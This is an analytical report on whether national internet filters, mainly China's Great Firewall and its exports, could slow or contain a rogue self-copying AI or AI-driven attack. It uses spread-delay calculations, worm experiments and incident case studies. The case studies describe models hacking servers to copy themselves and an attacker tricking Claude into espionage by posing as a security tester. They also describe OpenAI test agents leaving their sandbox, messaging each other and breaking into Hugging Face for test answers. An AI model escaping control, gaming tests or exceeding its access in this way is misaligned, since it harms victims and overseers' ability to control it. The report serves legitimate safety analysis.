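It is not publicly known whether officials intended the block. Wu compared the forged packets with those of known Great Firewall devices and found no exact match, which suggests either a new device or a known one in a new or faulty configuration. The block happened while most of the country was asleep, which is consistent with either a test or maintenance that went wrong.

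Either way, the equipment can evidently cut most web traffic between China and the rest of the world at once. A 74-minute cut in the middle of the night provides little evidence about whether the Chinese economy could withstand one lasting days.

### A flaw in the filter's own equipment

Fan and colleagues found that some of the devices that send false DNS answers were also leaking their own memory. In a DNS lookup, each part of the domain name is preceded by a number giving its length, and the faulty devices used this number without checking it. If a lookup for rsf.org, the site of Reporters Without Borders, gave the length of "org" as 32 characters instead of 3, the device read past the end of the message and copied 29 extra bytes of memory into its false answer. A single answer could leak at most 125 bytes.

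The researchers took measurements from October 2021 to April 2024. They sent traffic containing recognisable patterns past the filter and later recovered some of those patterns from its responses, which showed that the leaked memory included passing traffic. Some of the traffic at risk may have had no connection to China except that its route crossed the Chinese border. The operators applied a faulty repair in November 2023 and a complete one in March 2024.

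The flaw affected only one of at least three kinds of filtering device, and it let outsiders read fragments of memory but not take control. But it lasted at least two years in equipment that can be used to read much of the country's traffic. A person or AI system that found a more serious flaw might be able to disable the filter or use it to spy.

### Provincial filters

In August 2023, people in Henan, China's third most populous province, began reporting that they could not open sites that worked elsewhere in the country. Wu and colleagues rented machines in seven Chinese cities, including Henan's capital, Zhengzhou, and others in Singapore and the United States. On 10 July 2024, they sent connection requests for 10,000 popular sites between these machines. They had set up the machines never to send resets, so any reset that arrived had to come from equipment between them.

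Requests from Zhengzhou to other Chinese regions triggered resets for 122 of the sites on average, while requests between the other Chinese cities triggered none. The Great Firewall could not have caused these resets, because the requests never left China.

The researchers also tracked changes to the Henan blocklist between November 2023 and March 2025, with a seven-month gap. They checked a million popular domain names every day and 227 million every week. The Henan filter blocked 4.2 million names in total, while the national filter blocked 741,542, as reported in Radio Free Asia's *Regional Chinese censorship more aggressive than national Great Firewall* (2025). The Henan total is high partly because of crude rules, such as one that blocked every name ending in .com.au.

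Wu and colleagues could rent machines from only two Chinese cloud companies, so they may have missed filters on home or mobile connections in other provinces.

The Great Firewall inspects traffic in both directions, so researchers usually study it by sending requests into China from abroad. In their tests, the national filter blocked about 479 of the 10,000 names when requests came from inside China, but only 411 when they came from outside. The 68 names found only by the inside tests included google.com, nyt.com and docker.com, a site where programmers get software. The Henan filter did not react to outside requests at all. A foreign investigator who relied on remote tests would therefore underestimate how much a machine inside China cannot reach.

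### Exports of the filter

On 11 September 2025, the group Enlace Hacktivista published 572 gibibytes of internal files from Geedge Networks and a related research laboratory. Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, founded Geedge in 2018 to sell filtering systems. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) lists deployments in Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Myanmar, Ethiopia and China.

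Sheffey and colleagues extracted 6.9 million working domain names from the files and tested each one 25 times from every country where they had access to machines. They found 218,339 blocked in China, 113,796 in Pakistan and 3,131 in Myanmar. About 94% of the blocked names were missing from the two lists that censorship researchers use most, so earlier studies probably missed a lot of blocking. However, the leak contains few blocklists, and a name's presence in the files does not prove that Geedge's equipment blocked it.

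Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* reports that operators in Myanmar use Geedge equipment at the country's main internet exchange points to monitor as many as 81 million simultaneous connections. Pakistan connected its Geedge equipment to the remains of an older monitoring system.

Governments that buy internet censorship systems from the Chinese company Geedge do not fully control them. According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), Geedge employees in China manage the foreign systems remotely, and students at a Chinese laboratory received data about the clients' internet users. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* adds that clients can get new features through software updates after Geedge has tested them in China. A government that wants a sovereign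 internet can therefore come to rely on a foreign company to run it.

During an AI incident, this arrangement could let Geedge send the same blocking rule to several countries within hours. It also means that a bad update, or an intruder in Geedge's network, could affect all of those countries.

The leak also contains evidence of more filtering inside China. Global Voices reports test projects in Xinjiang, Fujian and Jiangsu. Sheffey and colleagues describe leaked notes about a mobile network in Quanzhou, a city in Fujian, where Geedge's software had lists of permitted and blocked sites and rules for intercepting app downloads. Wu and colleagues had found no provincial filter in Jiangsu, but they tested from a commercial data centre and might have missed a filter on a mobile network. China may be adding some of the internal controls that Russia has been installing since 2019.

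### American models inside China

The Great Firewall blocks ChatGPT and many other foreign services, and American AI companies refuse Chinese customers. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

Both barriers can be bypassed. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The alleged aim was distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

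The laboratories bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The resellers mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers to make detection harder.

Anthropic competes with these laboratories and supports export controls on chips, so it has an interest in its claims being believed. It traced the accounts through internet addresses and other records that outsiders cannot check. But OpenAI has made a similar claim, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got around its restrictions, according to Just Security.

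In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), asserts that the Chinese government probably knew about it. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out.

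Ordinary customers use the same grey market. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a Beijing office building where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, reports that such resellers advertise openly on the shopping site Taobao, take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and forward requests through accounts registered abroad. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes their suppliers, who include account farms, sellers of phone numbers for sign-up verification, and brokers of false identities.

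The security company Team Cymru has measured part of this trade by searching for relays, which are servers that pool many accounts and pass customers' requests on to the AI companies. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were on 457 networks, and no single host had more than about 11% of them.

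Over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays in one US cluster and uploaded about 14 terabytes in eight days. Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic, uploading 58 times as much as they downloaded. Team Cymru considers this consistent with large-scale automated querying. However, it could not read the requests, and programmers who paste in a lot of code and get short answers might produce a similar ratio.

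The Chinese government does not officially approve of the relays. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, reports that the Ministry of State Security warned developers in June 2026 about leaks and backdoors in these services. But Chinese police could easily find a business that advertises on Taobao and takes payment through WeChat, so the government may not have tried very hard to stop the trade. The trade's survival is therefore weak evidence about what the Great Firewall could stop.

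### Chinese models outside China

People outside China can get Chinese models much more easily than people in China can get foreign ones, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Hiebert reported that by late 2025 these open models were more popular worldwide than American ones.

The Chinese government now has doubts about this openness. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) describes meetings at which officials discussed new export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. Such limits could restrict overseas access to future models, but not to those already published.

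The American agencies say that Moonshot used answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train Kimi K2, whose weights Moonshot then published. If so, some capabilities that OpenAI tried to keep out of China entered through its own service and then became available abroad as a free download. Anthropic warns that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development.

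### Using the filter against an AI system

The Great Firewall would be most useful against a dangerous AI system abroad whose IP addresses or domain names officials already knew. Officials could block these at a few border networks, and Chinese users and machines would soon lose ordinary access to the system. If an automated attack were spreading over the encrypted web, officials could repeat the August 2025 block of port 443 for all users. That might allow some hours for repairs, but it would seriously harm trade, and an attack that used other ports could continue.

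An AI agent that officials had not identified would be much harder to stop, because its encrypted traffic could look like ordinary office work. The filter could record addresses, site names, timing and data volume, but not what the agent was doing.

Team Cymru had the same problem with the relays. Anthropic could examine the requests on its own servers and recognised the distillation campaigns by their repetitive prompts. As the model's supplier, it also uncovered the AI-run espionage campaign of 2025. The supplier of a hosted model is much better placed than a border filter to spot misuse, but no supplier monitors an open-weight model running on a private server.

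DomainTools' *Inside the Great Firewall Part 2* (2025) describes a gateway product in the leaked files that can intercept encrypted connections. To do this, a gateway generally has to pose as the site the user is visiting, and the user's device has to accept a certificate that identifies the gateway as that site. A government could require the certificate on phones and office computers, but it would be harder to impose on a server that a rogue AI controlled.

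If the AI were already running inside China, the border filter would not inspect its traffic to Chinese targets. Provincial filters like Henan's might catch some of it, although Henan's filter inspects only traffic leaving the province and looks for banned site names. The authorities would have to rely on cloud companies, where China has advantages. Alibaba's identity checks were strict enough to turn away a team of researchers, and three large technology companies withdrew their companion apps when a rule required it.

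But a company can switch off only what it knows it is running. A copy running under a stolen identity at a small hosting firm could go unnoticed for some time, and the relay operators have already shown how widely a service can spread its servers.

The filter could also help keep an AI that started in China from reaching other countries, because it can cut outgoing connections as well as incoming ones. Only the Chinese government can order this, so a foreign government that detected the AI first would have to persuade officials in Beijing that the danger was real.

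## Whether network borders slow the spread of an AI system or an attack

As far as is publicly known, no government has had to stop a self-copying AI system at its border, so nobody has measured how long a filter would delay one. A simple calculation with invented starting figures gives a rough idea, though a real incident would not follow those figures closely.

### How much delay a partial barrier buys

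Suppose the number of running copies of a rogue AI in one country doubles at a steady pace, and each copy has the same small chance per hour of planting another copy abroad. The expected number of crossings per hour then doubles at the same pace.

A filter then cuts the number of crossings by a factor k. If it stops 99% of them, k is 100. The AI now needs 100 times as many copies to produce the crossings it would have produced with an open border, and it gets them by doubling a few more times:

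delay = log2(k) × doubling time

Here log2(k) is the number of doublings that turn 1 into k, which is about 6.6 for k = 100. A filter that blocks 99% of attempted crossings therefore delays the first successful one by about a week if copies double daily, and by less than seven hours if they double hourly.

Stricter filtering adds little delay. Raising the filtering rate from 90% to 99% adds 3.3 doubling times, as does raising it from 99% to 99.9%, but each step probably blocks much more legitimate traffic.

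The doubling time matters a great deal, and the evidence on it varies widely. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an open-weight model broke into a server, installed a copy of itself there and set that copy to attack the next server. In one run, the model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy kept up that pace, a 99% filter would delay the spread by three to seven hours. However, the researchers had given the model the addresses of easy targets, and a system outside the experiment would need time to find them.

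In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Their worm uses an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine. In 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines, it copied itself to about 20 on average, doubling roughly every day and a half. At that pace, a filter that blocked 99% of its attempts to cross a network border would delay the worm by about ten days. The true doubling time may be shorter, because on such a small network the worm soon ran short of easy targets.

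Worms spread quickly long before they had any AI. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) describes how the Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours in July 2001. The number of infected computers doubled about every 45 minutes on average, so a filter that blocked 99% of the worm's traffic would have delayed it by about five hours.

### The chance of keeping a system out altogether

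A border filter can prevent spread abroad, not just delay it, if the outbreak ends at home, either because officials shut the system down or because it runs out of machines it can break into. The filter then has only a limited number of crossings to stop. Suppose open borders would allow an expected 200 crossings over the whole outbreak. Blocking 99% of them leaves an expected 2, and if crossings are independent, the chance that none gets through is e^−2, or 13.5%. Blocking 99.9% leaves an expected 0.2 and raises that chance to 82%.

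| Crossings blocked | Delay in doublings | Delay if copies double daily | Delay if copies double hourly | Expected crossings (200 if open) | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 | 3.3 days | 3.3 hours | 20 | almost zero |
| 99% | 6.6 | 6.6 days | 6.6 hours | 2 | 13.5% |
| 99.9% | 10.0 | 10 days | 10 hours | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 13.3 | 13.3 days | 13.3 hours | 0.02 | 98% |

Blocking the last fraction of a percent can therefore decide whether containment works, even though it adds only a few doublings of delay. Neither of the two big national filters seems to come close to blocking that much. Russians use VPNs widely, and shops on Taobao sell access to American AI models that the Great Firewall blocks. These leaks are a fair comparison for an AI system trying to get through, because they come from people who are trying to do the same.

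The figure of 200 depends on how soon the outbreak ends. If the system doubles seven more times before officials stop it, the expected number of crossings rises about 128-fold, more than cancelling the effect of a 99% filter. Containment at the border therefore depends on someone shutting the system down fairly soon at home. Even a single copy that gets through can multiply abroad without crossing the border again.

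For an attack that doesn't copy itself, only the second calculation applies. If a criminal directs an AI agent at 200 foreign hospitals, a filter that blocks 99% of attacks would let about two through. That would protect the other 198, but the criminal can run the agent again the next day.

### What travel restrictions did in pandemics

Travel bans offer some evidence, since an epidemic also grows exponentially and crosses borders in small numbers at first. Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues (2011), in *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1*, reconstructed the swine flu pandemic with a model of 3,362 population areas, linked by data on flights and commuting. Air traffic to and from Mexico, where the outbreak began, fell by about 40%, which delayed the first imported case in other countries by less than three days on average. A 90% cut would have delayed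 it by about two weeks. Even restrictions that began six weeks before the international alert would have delayed it by less than 20 days. The delays are short because they follow a logarithmic rule equivalent to the formula above.

Cooper, Pitman and colleagues (2006) concluded in *Delaying the International Spread of Pandemic Influenza* that limits on air travel would usually be of "surprisingly little value" unless almost all travel stopped.

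Near-total travel bans appear to work better. A 2020 review, *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings*, includes a simulation in which the average delay before an infected traveller left the source country was 5.3 days with an 80% restriction, 11.7 days with 90% and 131.7 days with 99%. Going from 90% to 99% increased the delay elevenfold, while the simple formula would only double it. A likely reason is that the simulated epidemic peaked and declined, so a strict enough restriction could outlast it.

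A ban also has to come early to work. Borgs, Huang and Zhao (2025) proved this in *Travel Bans vs. Other Disease Mitigation Measures* for a mathematical model of two large communities with some travel between them. By the time the outbreak has reached a noticeable share of the first community, travellers have already carried enough infections to the second to sustain an epidemic there, so a ban hardly changes the final number of cases. Reducing transmission inside the second community works even without a ban, if the reduction is large enough. The equivalent for AI would be patching machines, checking who rents powerful chips and isolating infected networks in the receiving country.

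Simulations in *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures* (2026) show that if a disease can sustain itself in the receiving community, the benefit of a complete travel ban falls rapidly to zero once the ban is delayed beyond the first few weeks. Seven doublings take three weeks for a flu that doubles every three days, but would take only seven hours for software that doubled every hour.

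Governments are unlikely to notice that quickly. Air and colleagues cite a figure from Mandiant, a security company, that the median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion. If the number of copies doubled daily, one copy would become about a thousand in that time. An emergency cut-off like the one Russia has rehearsed would therefore probably come after the first copies had crossed the border, whereas a filter that runs all the time would at least already be in place.

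Moore and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for ordinary worms by simulating Code Red on a map of the real internet. To contain a realistic worm, defences had to react automatically within minutes and block nearly all the paths it could take. They also advised against designing defences for the average outbreak, because chance made some outbreaks much worse. After four hours, a Code Red-like worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but in some simulations it found targets early and infected 80% or more.

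An early study of Covid-19, *Impact of international travel and border control measures on the global spread*, found that travel and border controls probably slowed the export of cases from mainland China but could not contain the spread. By 2023, after every country had tried some kind of border control, a synthesis of published reviews, *Effectiveness of international border control measures during the COVID-19 pandemic*, still called the role of these controls in reducing transmission unclear.

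Spreading across a border does not always lead to an outbreak, though. SARS reached more than two dozen countries in 2003 and still died out. Patients became most infectious well after their symptoms began, so hospitals had time to isolate them. A rogue AI might spread without first showing signs that would give people time to contain it.

### An agent that looks for the gap

The comparison with disease is most misleading when an AI agent aims to reach foreign machines. The agent can try one route after another, whereas people with flu do not choose their flights in order to spread it.

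If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, 69 attempts give a 50% chance of at least one success, and 459 give a 99% chance. An automated agent could make that many attempts in minutes, unless someone noticed the failures and stepped in. The delay would then depend on how fast the agent could search, and the 6.6 doublings in the formula would greatly overstate it.

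Real filters also block some routes more than others. A state might block 99% of traffic by closing almost every route but leaving one fully open, which an average would not show. During China's 74-minute block in August 2025, encrypted web connections failed but the usual port for remote login kept working. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, the model usually copied itself through this kind of remote login, so the block would not have stopped it.

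Copies could also share what they find. When one copy of the worm built by Guan and colleagues found a password, it passed the password to the others, which could use it on other machines moments later. A copy that found a way across a border could presumably share that too, so the others would not have to find it themselves.

To filter out a worm, a network border must also recognise its traffic. Moore and colleagues compared two ways of blocking a worm. One uses a list of infected addresses, which defenders must update each time the worm infects another machine. The other uses a signature, a pattern in the worm's own data, and one signature can stop any number of copies. Defenders using signatures could therefore react much more slowly and still contain the worm, but signatures work only if the worm keeps the same form. A worm that writes a new attack for each target may not have a stable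 signature, which would leave defenders with the address list and less time to react.

Complete containment is possible on a small scale. Guan and colleagues kept their worm inside the laboratory by blocking all outgoing traffic by default and serving stored copies of any software it tried to download. They ran these controls outside the machines the worm could reach, which was sensible because the worm rewrote parts of its own code several times. To do the same, a country would need something like Russia's list of permitted sites for all its foreign traffic, on wired lines as well as mobile ones, and few economies could withstand that for long.

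### What has to cross

Throttling a connection can delay the transfer of a large AI model, but not most other threats, such as viruses, because they are too small. A one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours to move at 1 gigabit a second, but about 93 days if the connection is slowed a thousandfold, to 1 megabit a second. Emails and simple web pages would still get through at that speed.

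The models that have copied themselves in experiments are smaller. The largest one that Air and colleagues used is about 119 gigabytes and would take 16 minutes to transfer at the faster speed and 11 days at the slower one. A system could also split its file among many connections. If the limit applied to each connection separately, a hundred connections at 1 megabit a second would move the terabyte in less than a day.

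National filters already let through files of this size. Team Cymru saw 14 terabytes go from China and Hong Kong to American relay servers in eight days, enough for 14 copies of a one-terabyte model. But some of that traffic came from Hong Kong, which the Great Firewall does not cover.

Throttling does little against an open-weight model, because the receiving country probably has copies of it already. In some of the experiments, agents downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, instead of transferring it from the infected machine, though the researchers hadn't suggested this. An agent that finds a copy across the border only has to send its instructions and the software that lets the model operate a computer. If these came to 10 megabytes, sending them would take 80 seconds even at 1 megabit a second.

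So the size of the file protects against the theft or escape of a secret model that exists only on a company's servers, as most of the strongest models do. But file size offers hardly any protection against a worm that runs on a model anyone can download, which is the kind both research teams built.

A copy also needs a computer that can run it. The models in the experiments by Air and colleagues need one or two data-centre chips of the kind Nvidia sells for AI work. Few internet-facing servers have such chips, and the researchers think that finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle to copying in the wild. Even on easy targets, their best open-weight model completed a copy in only a third of the runs in which it did not refuse the task. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model from Anthropic, succeeded in 81%, although it was installing another company's open-weight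 model, not itself. A shortage of chips in the receiving country would reduce the number of successful crossings, as a filter would.

The worm that Guan and colleagues built gets around part of this problem. It can infect a cheap device with no AI chip, such as a camera or an office computer, and have that device send its queries to an infected machine that has one. A border filter might be more useful here than the formula implies. If the machine with the chip is in one country and the devices without chips are in another, cutting the link between them would leave the devices with code but no model to direct it. The benefit would last until the worm captured a suitable machine in the same country as the devices. In separate tests, the worm set up its model on such machines in 69% of 32 attempts.

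### Different software fails separately

Countries that build their own software might gain some protection even if their network borders were easy to cross, because a flaw in one country's systems would not exist in another's.

This kind of diversity affects the doubling time itself. In the model that Moore and colleagues use, a worm that tries addresses at random grows at the rate

β = r × N / 2^32

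where r is the number of addresses each infected machine tries per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2^32 is the number of possible addresses under the older and still common addressing system. If half of the vulnerable machines switch to different software, N falls by half and each doubling takes twice as long. A filter adds a certain number of doublings, so its delay doubles as well.

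The most popular example of the effect of separate software is the outage of 19 July 2024. A faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to The Straits Times' *Tech Outage Leaves China Unscathed Showcasing Drive for Selfsufficiency*. The outage disrupted airports, banks and hospitals around the world, but in China it mainly affected foreign companies. An analyst at the research firm Gartner, quoted in CNBC's *Here’s why China was largely unaffected by Friday’s IT outage* (2024), saw almost no effect on public life there.

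Russia also escaped the outage. CrowdStrike had no known customers there, and the Kremlin, the big banks and the airlines reported no problems, according to Reuters' *Sanctioned Russia emerges unscathed in global IT outage* (2024). Russia's digital development ministry credited its policy of replacing foreign software.

The outage is good evidence that separate suppliers fail separately, but not about filters. CrowdStrike had no computers to send the update to in Russia and few in China, and nothing at either border stopped it. The outage was also not an attack. An attacker who wanted to hit Russia would have looked for flaws in Russian products. Eldar Murtazin, an IT expert, told Reuters that Russian software could fail in the same way if its makers did not test updates properly. A country that moves everyone to one domestic supplier also creates a new shared point of failure, as the strikes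 on Yandex showed.

NotPetya, a destructive worm, spread from Ukraine on 27 June 2017. Guan and colleagues put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. Ukrainian authorities blamed Russia, but the worm also hit Russia's biggest oil company and Russian banks, as Reuters reported that day in *Cyber Attack Strikes Airports, Banks, and Oil Giants in Russia and Ukraine* (2017). Russia had not yet installed its TSPU filters, so the attack does not show whether they would have slowed the worm.

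The Danish shipping company Maersk was among the worst affected. Maersk's former security chief, Adam Banks, recalls in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* (2025) that only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked. The worm also destroyed the company's domain controllers, the servers that check who may log in to a Windows network. Maersk had about 150, each meant to back up the others, but they all ran the same software on the same network.

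One copy survived because a power cut had taken it offline. It was more likely in Lagos, Nigeria, than in Ghana. Banks says it was in Lagos, as does his colleague Andy Powell in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms*, although The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History* and many other retellings place it in Ghana. A local administrator took out the hard drive, Maersk's corporate jet collected it, and the company rebuilt its network from that copy. Banks estimates that this saved up to four weeks. Maersk's Linux machines and mainframes also escaped infection, which is a point in favour of using mixed software.

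The Lagos server survived because it was completely disconnected, which an organisation can arrange in any country by keeping a backup unplugged. Its survival is not evidence for national network borders. Nigeria had not cut itself off, and the worm reached Maersk's other offices, in many countries, through the company's own network.

The recovery also depended on open borders. Maersk brought in 10,000 extra people from IBM and the consulting firm Deloitte. It used those companies' networks and Microsoft's to send clean software to its offices around the world. Even with this help, Maersk needed three months to get fully back online. A company behind a national filter, or under sanctions, might have found the same help much harder to get.

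### Shared code and late patches

Software built for one country often contains the same open-source code as software used elsewhere. Russia's Astra Linux and China's Kylin, for example, are both versions of Linux, so a flaw in Linux's core code may exist in both of them and in most of the world's servers.

Guan and colleagues tested their worm on machines with two such flaws, Linux vulnerabilities that became public in the spring of 2026, after the worm's model had been trained. The worm read the published instructions and took full control of the machine in 28 of 40 attempts. It would need no special knowledge of a country's software if that software contained the same flaw.

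An adaptive worm weakens the argument for diversity in another way. Code Red could use only one flaw, so a machine that ran different software was safe from it. The test network in the worm experiment had many versions of Linux and Windows as well as small connected devices, and the worm still spread to 62% of the network. This shows that variety alone won't stop such a worm if every system has some weakness. The researchers had planted at least one vulnerability on every machine, so the experiment doesn't show that the worm could have entered well-maintained systems.

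Variety in software may still slow the spread. The worm did noticeably worse when it had to gain full control of a Windows machine than when it attacked familiar Linux services. The researchers think this is partly because AI models have seen fewer examples of running Windows by typed commands. The models have presumably seen even fewer examples of an obscure national product. But fewer honest researchers look for flaws in obscure products, so the remaining flaws may be easier to find for anyone who looks.

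Patches also have to cross borders. In the autumn of 2022, Windows users in Russia began complaining that they could not get updates from Microsoft, according to Meduza's *Russian tech ministry credits import substituted software with sparing county from Friday* (2024). Many Russian organisations still used Windows, so they were exposed to its old flaws and had more trouble getting the patches. China has a milder version of this problem. Its filter blocks the software site docker.com, and the network at Tencent's cloud slowed GitHub.

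Even connected organisations are slow to patch. Most owners of machines vulnerable to Code Red took 16 days to fix them, and thousands had not done so after six weeks. Months before the WannaCry worm and NotPetya struck, Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw they both used.

An isolated network can easily lose more time through late patches than it gains from its filter. If a worm's copies double daily, blocking 99% of border crossings delays its spread by about a week. If the same isolation delays a critical patch by two weeks, the worm has about a week longer to attack unpatched machines than it would have with an open border.

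## Detecting and attributing an AI attack that comes from another country

A delay at the border helps only if someone notices the attack in the meantime. Investigators then have to attribute the attack, which means establishing who or what caused it. They need to find out which machine it came from, which model directed it, who was running the model, and whether they intended the result. Different organisations, often in different countries, hold the evidence on each point.

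### Who can see what

Four kinds of organisation can each observe part of an AI attack:

| Observer | What it can see | What it usually cannot see | When it sees little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, answers and account details | What really happened on the target's machines; any use of other companies' models | The attacker runs an open-weight model |
| Cloud company | Who rents its machines, how much computing they use and how much data they send | What the customer's software is doing | The attacker uses private machines |
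| Network operator | Addresses, timing and volume of traffic | The content of encrypted traffic | The traffic takes another route or blends in with ordinary use |
| Victim | Logs, stolen passwords, altered files and damage | Who controls the machine that the attack came from | The attacker avoids or erases the logs |

The provider of a hosted model is best placed to see what an attacker is trying to do, because it can read the attacker's instructions. A network operator has to infer this from traffic patterns. Team Cymru, for example, could measure the traffic that Chinese users sent to American relay servers but could not read the requests.

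Suppose an agent attacks a hospital in Brazil from a rented server in Russia, using a model that an American company hosts. The hospital's logs contain the server's address, and an investigation might go like this:

1. Brazil's response team asks the Russian cloud company who rented the server.
2. The cloud company finds a customer's name, which may be false, and a stream of connections to the American provider.
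3. The provider searches for accounts that sent requests from that server at those times, and reads the prompts.

Steps 2 and 3 each depend on a company in another country. If the Russian company doesn't reply, the Brazilians may never learn that an American company has the prompts. The investigation can also start with the American company, if it notices the misuse and warns the hospital. Nobody then needs the Russian company's help to discover the attack.

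If the attacker instead runs an open-weight model on a private machine in Russia, no provider receives the prompts and no cloud company has a record of the customer. The hospital still has its own logs, and the Russian network operator may have records of the traffic. Russia's TSPU equipment could make those records detailed, but the Brazilians could see them only if the Russian authorities agreed.

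### The espionage campaign of 2025

A case from September 2025 shows how much an AI provider can see of an attack that uses its model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

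The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but the group used it anyway. This suggests that a supplier's refusal to serve a country won't stop that country's government from using the model. The case is weak evidence about the Great Firewall, because a state-sponsored group can presumably get past its own country's filter whenever it wants.

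The group was caught because its requests had to go through Anthropic's servers. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity, and over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its records showed thousands of requests, at peak times several per second, too fast for a person to type. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, a sign that it was analysing stolen files.

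The victims would have found this much harder to work out. The group mostly used standard open-source tools, so there was little custom malware to identify it by. Each target could see only its own intrusion, while Anthropic could see that about 30 of them belonged to one operation.

Even so, Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, not of any other model. Claude also sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so its account of a break-in was unreliable, and the target could check it better. Banning the accounts did not remove the intruders from networks they had already entered, and there was evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams. The targets therefore needed a warning, which would be harder to deliver to an organisation in a country that distrusts American companies.

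Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), but Anthropic's report contains none of the evidence for this. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) notes that outside researchers were much more measured about the discovery's significance. A foreign government would have had to trust an American company on both the attribution and the significance.

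Google reported in November 2025 that Russian military hackers were using AI to write malicious scripts aimed at Ukrainian targets, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider would have had prompts to examine.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 Hugging Face, the public library of AI models, noticed an AI attack before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Without being told to, some of its agents left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

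The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's investigation, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the tests.

The two companies learned about the attack at different times:

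| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team sees agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and decide that the test can continue | |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline; tests resume two days later | |
| 9–13 July | Does not notice the attack on Hugging Face | Security tools produce warnings; staff cut off the agents on 13 July |
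| 16 July | | Announces an attack by an unidentified AI system |
| 17 July | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | |
| 19 July | Investigates an alert about its own network, but sees no connection with Hugging Face | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company | Replies that it has already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | |

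OpenAI had the best information about the attack but did not use it in time. It could read the agents' instructions and written reasoning, and it had several early warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen agents using it in May. OpenAI had also run the test without the safeguards it uses for customers. When it later applied one of its review systems to records of the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions.

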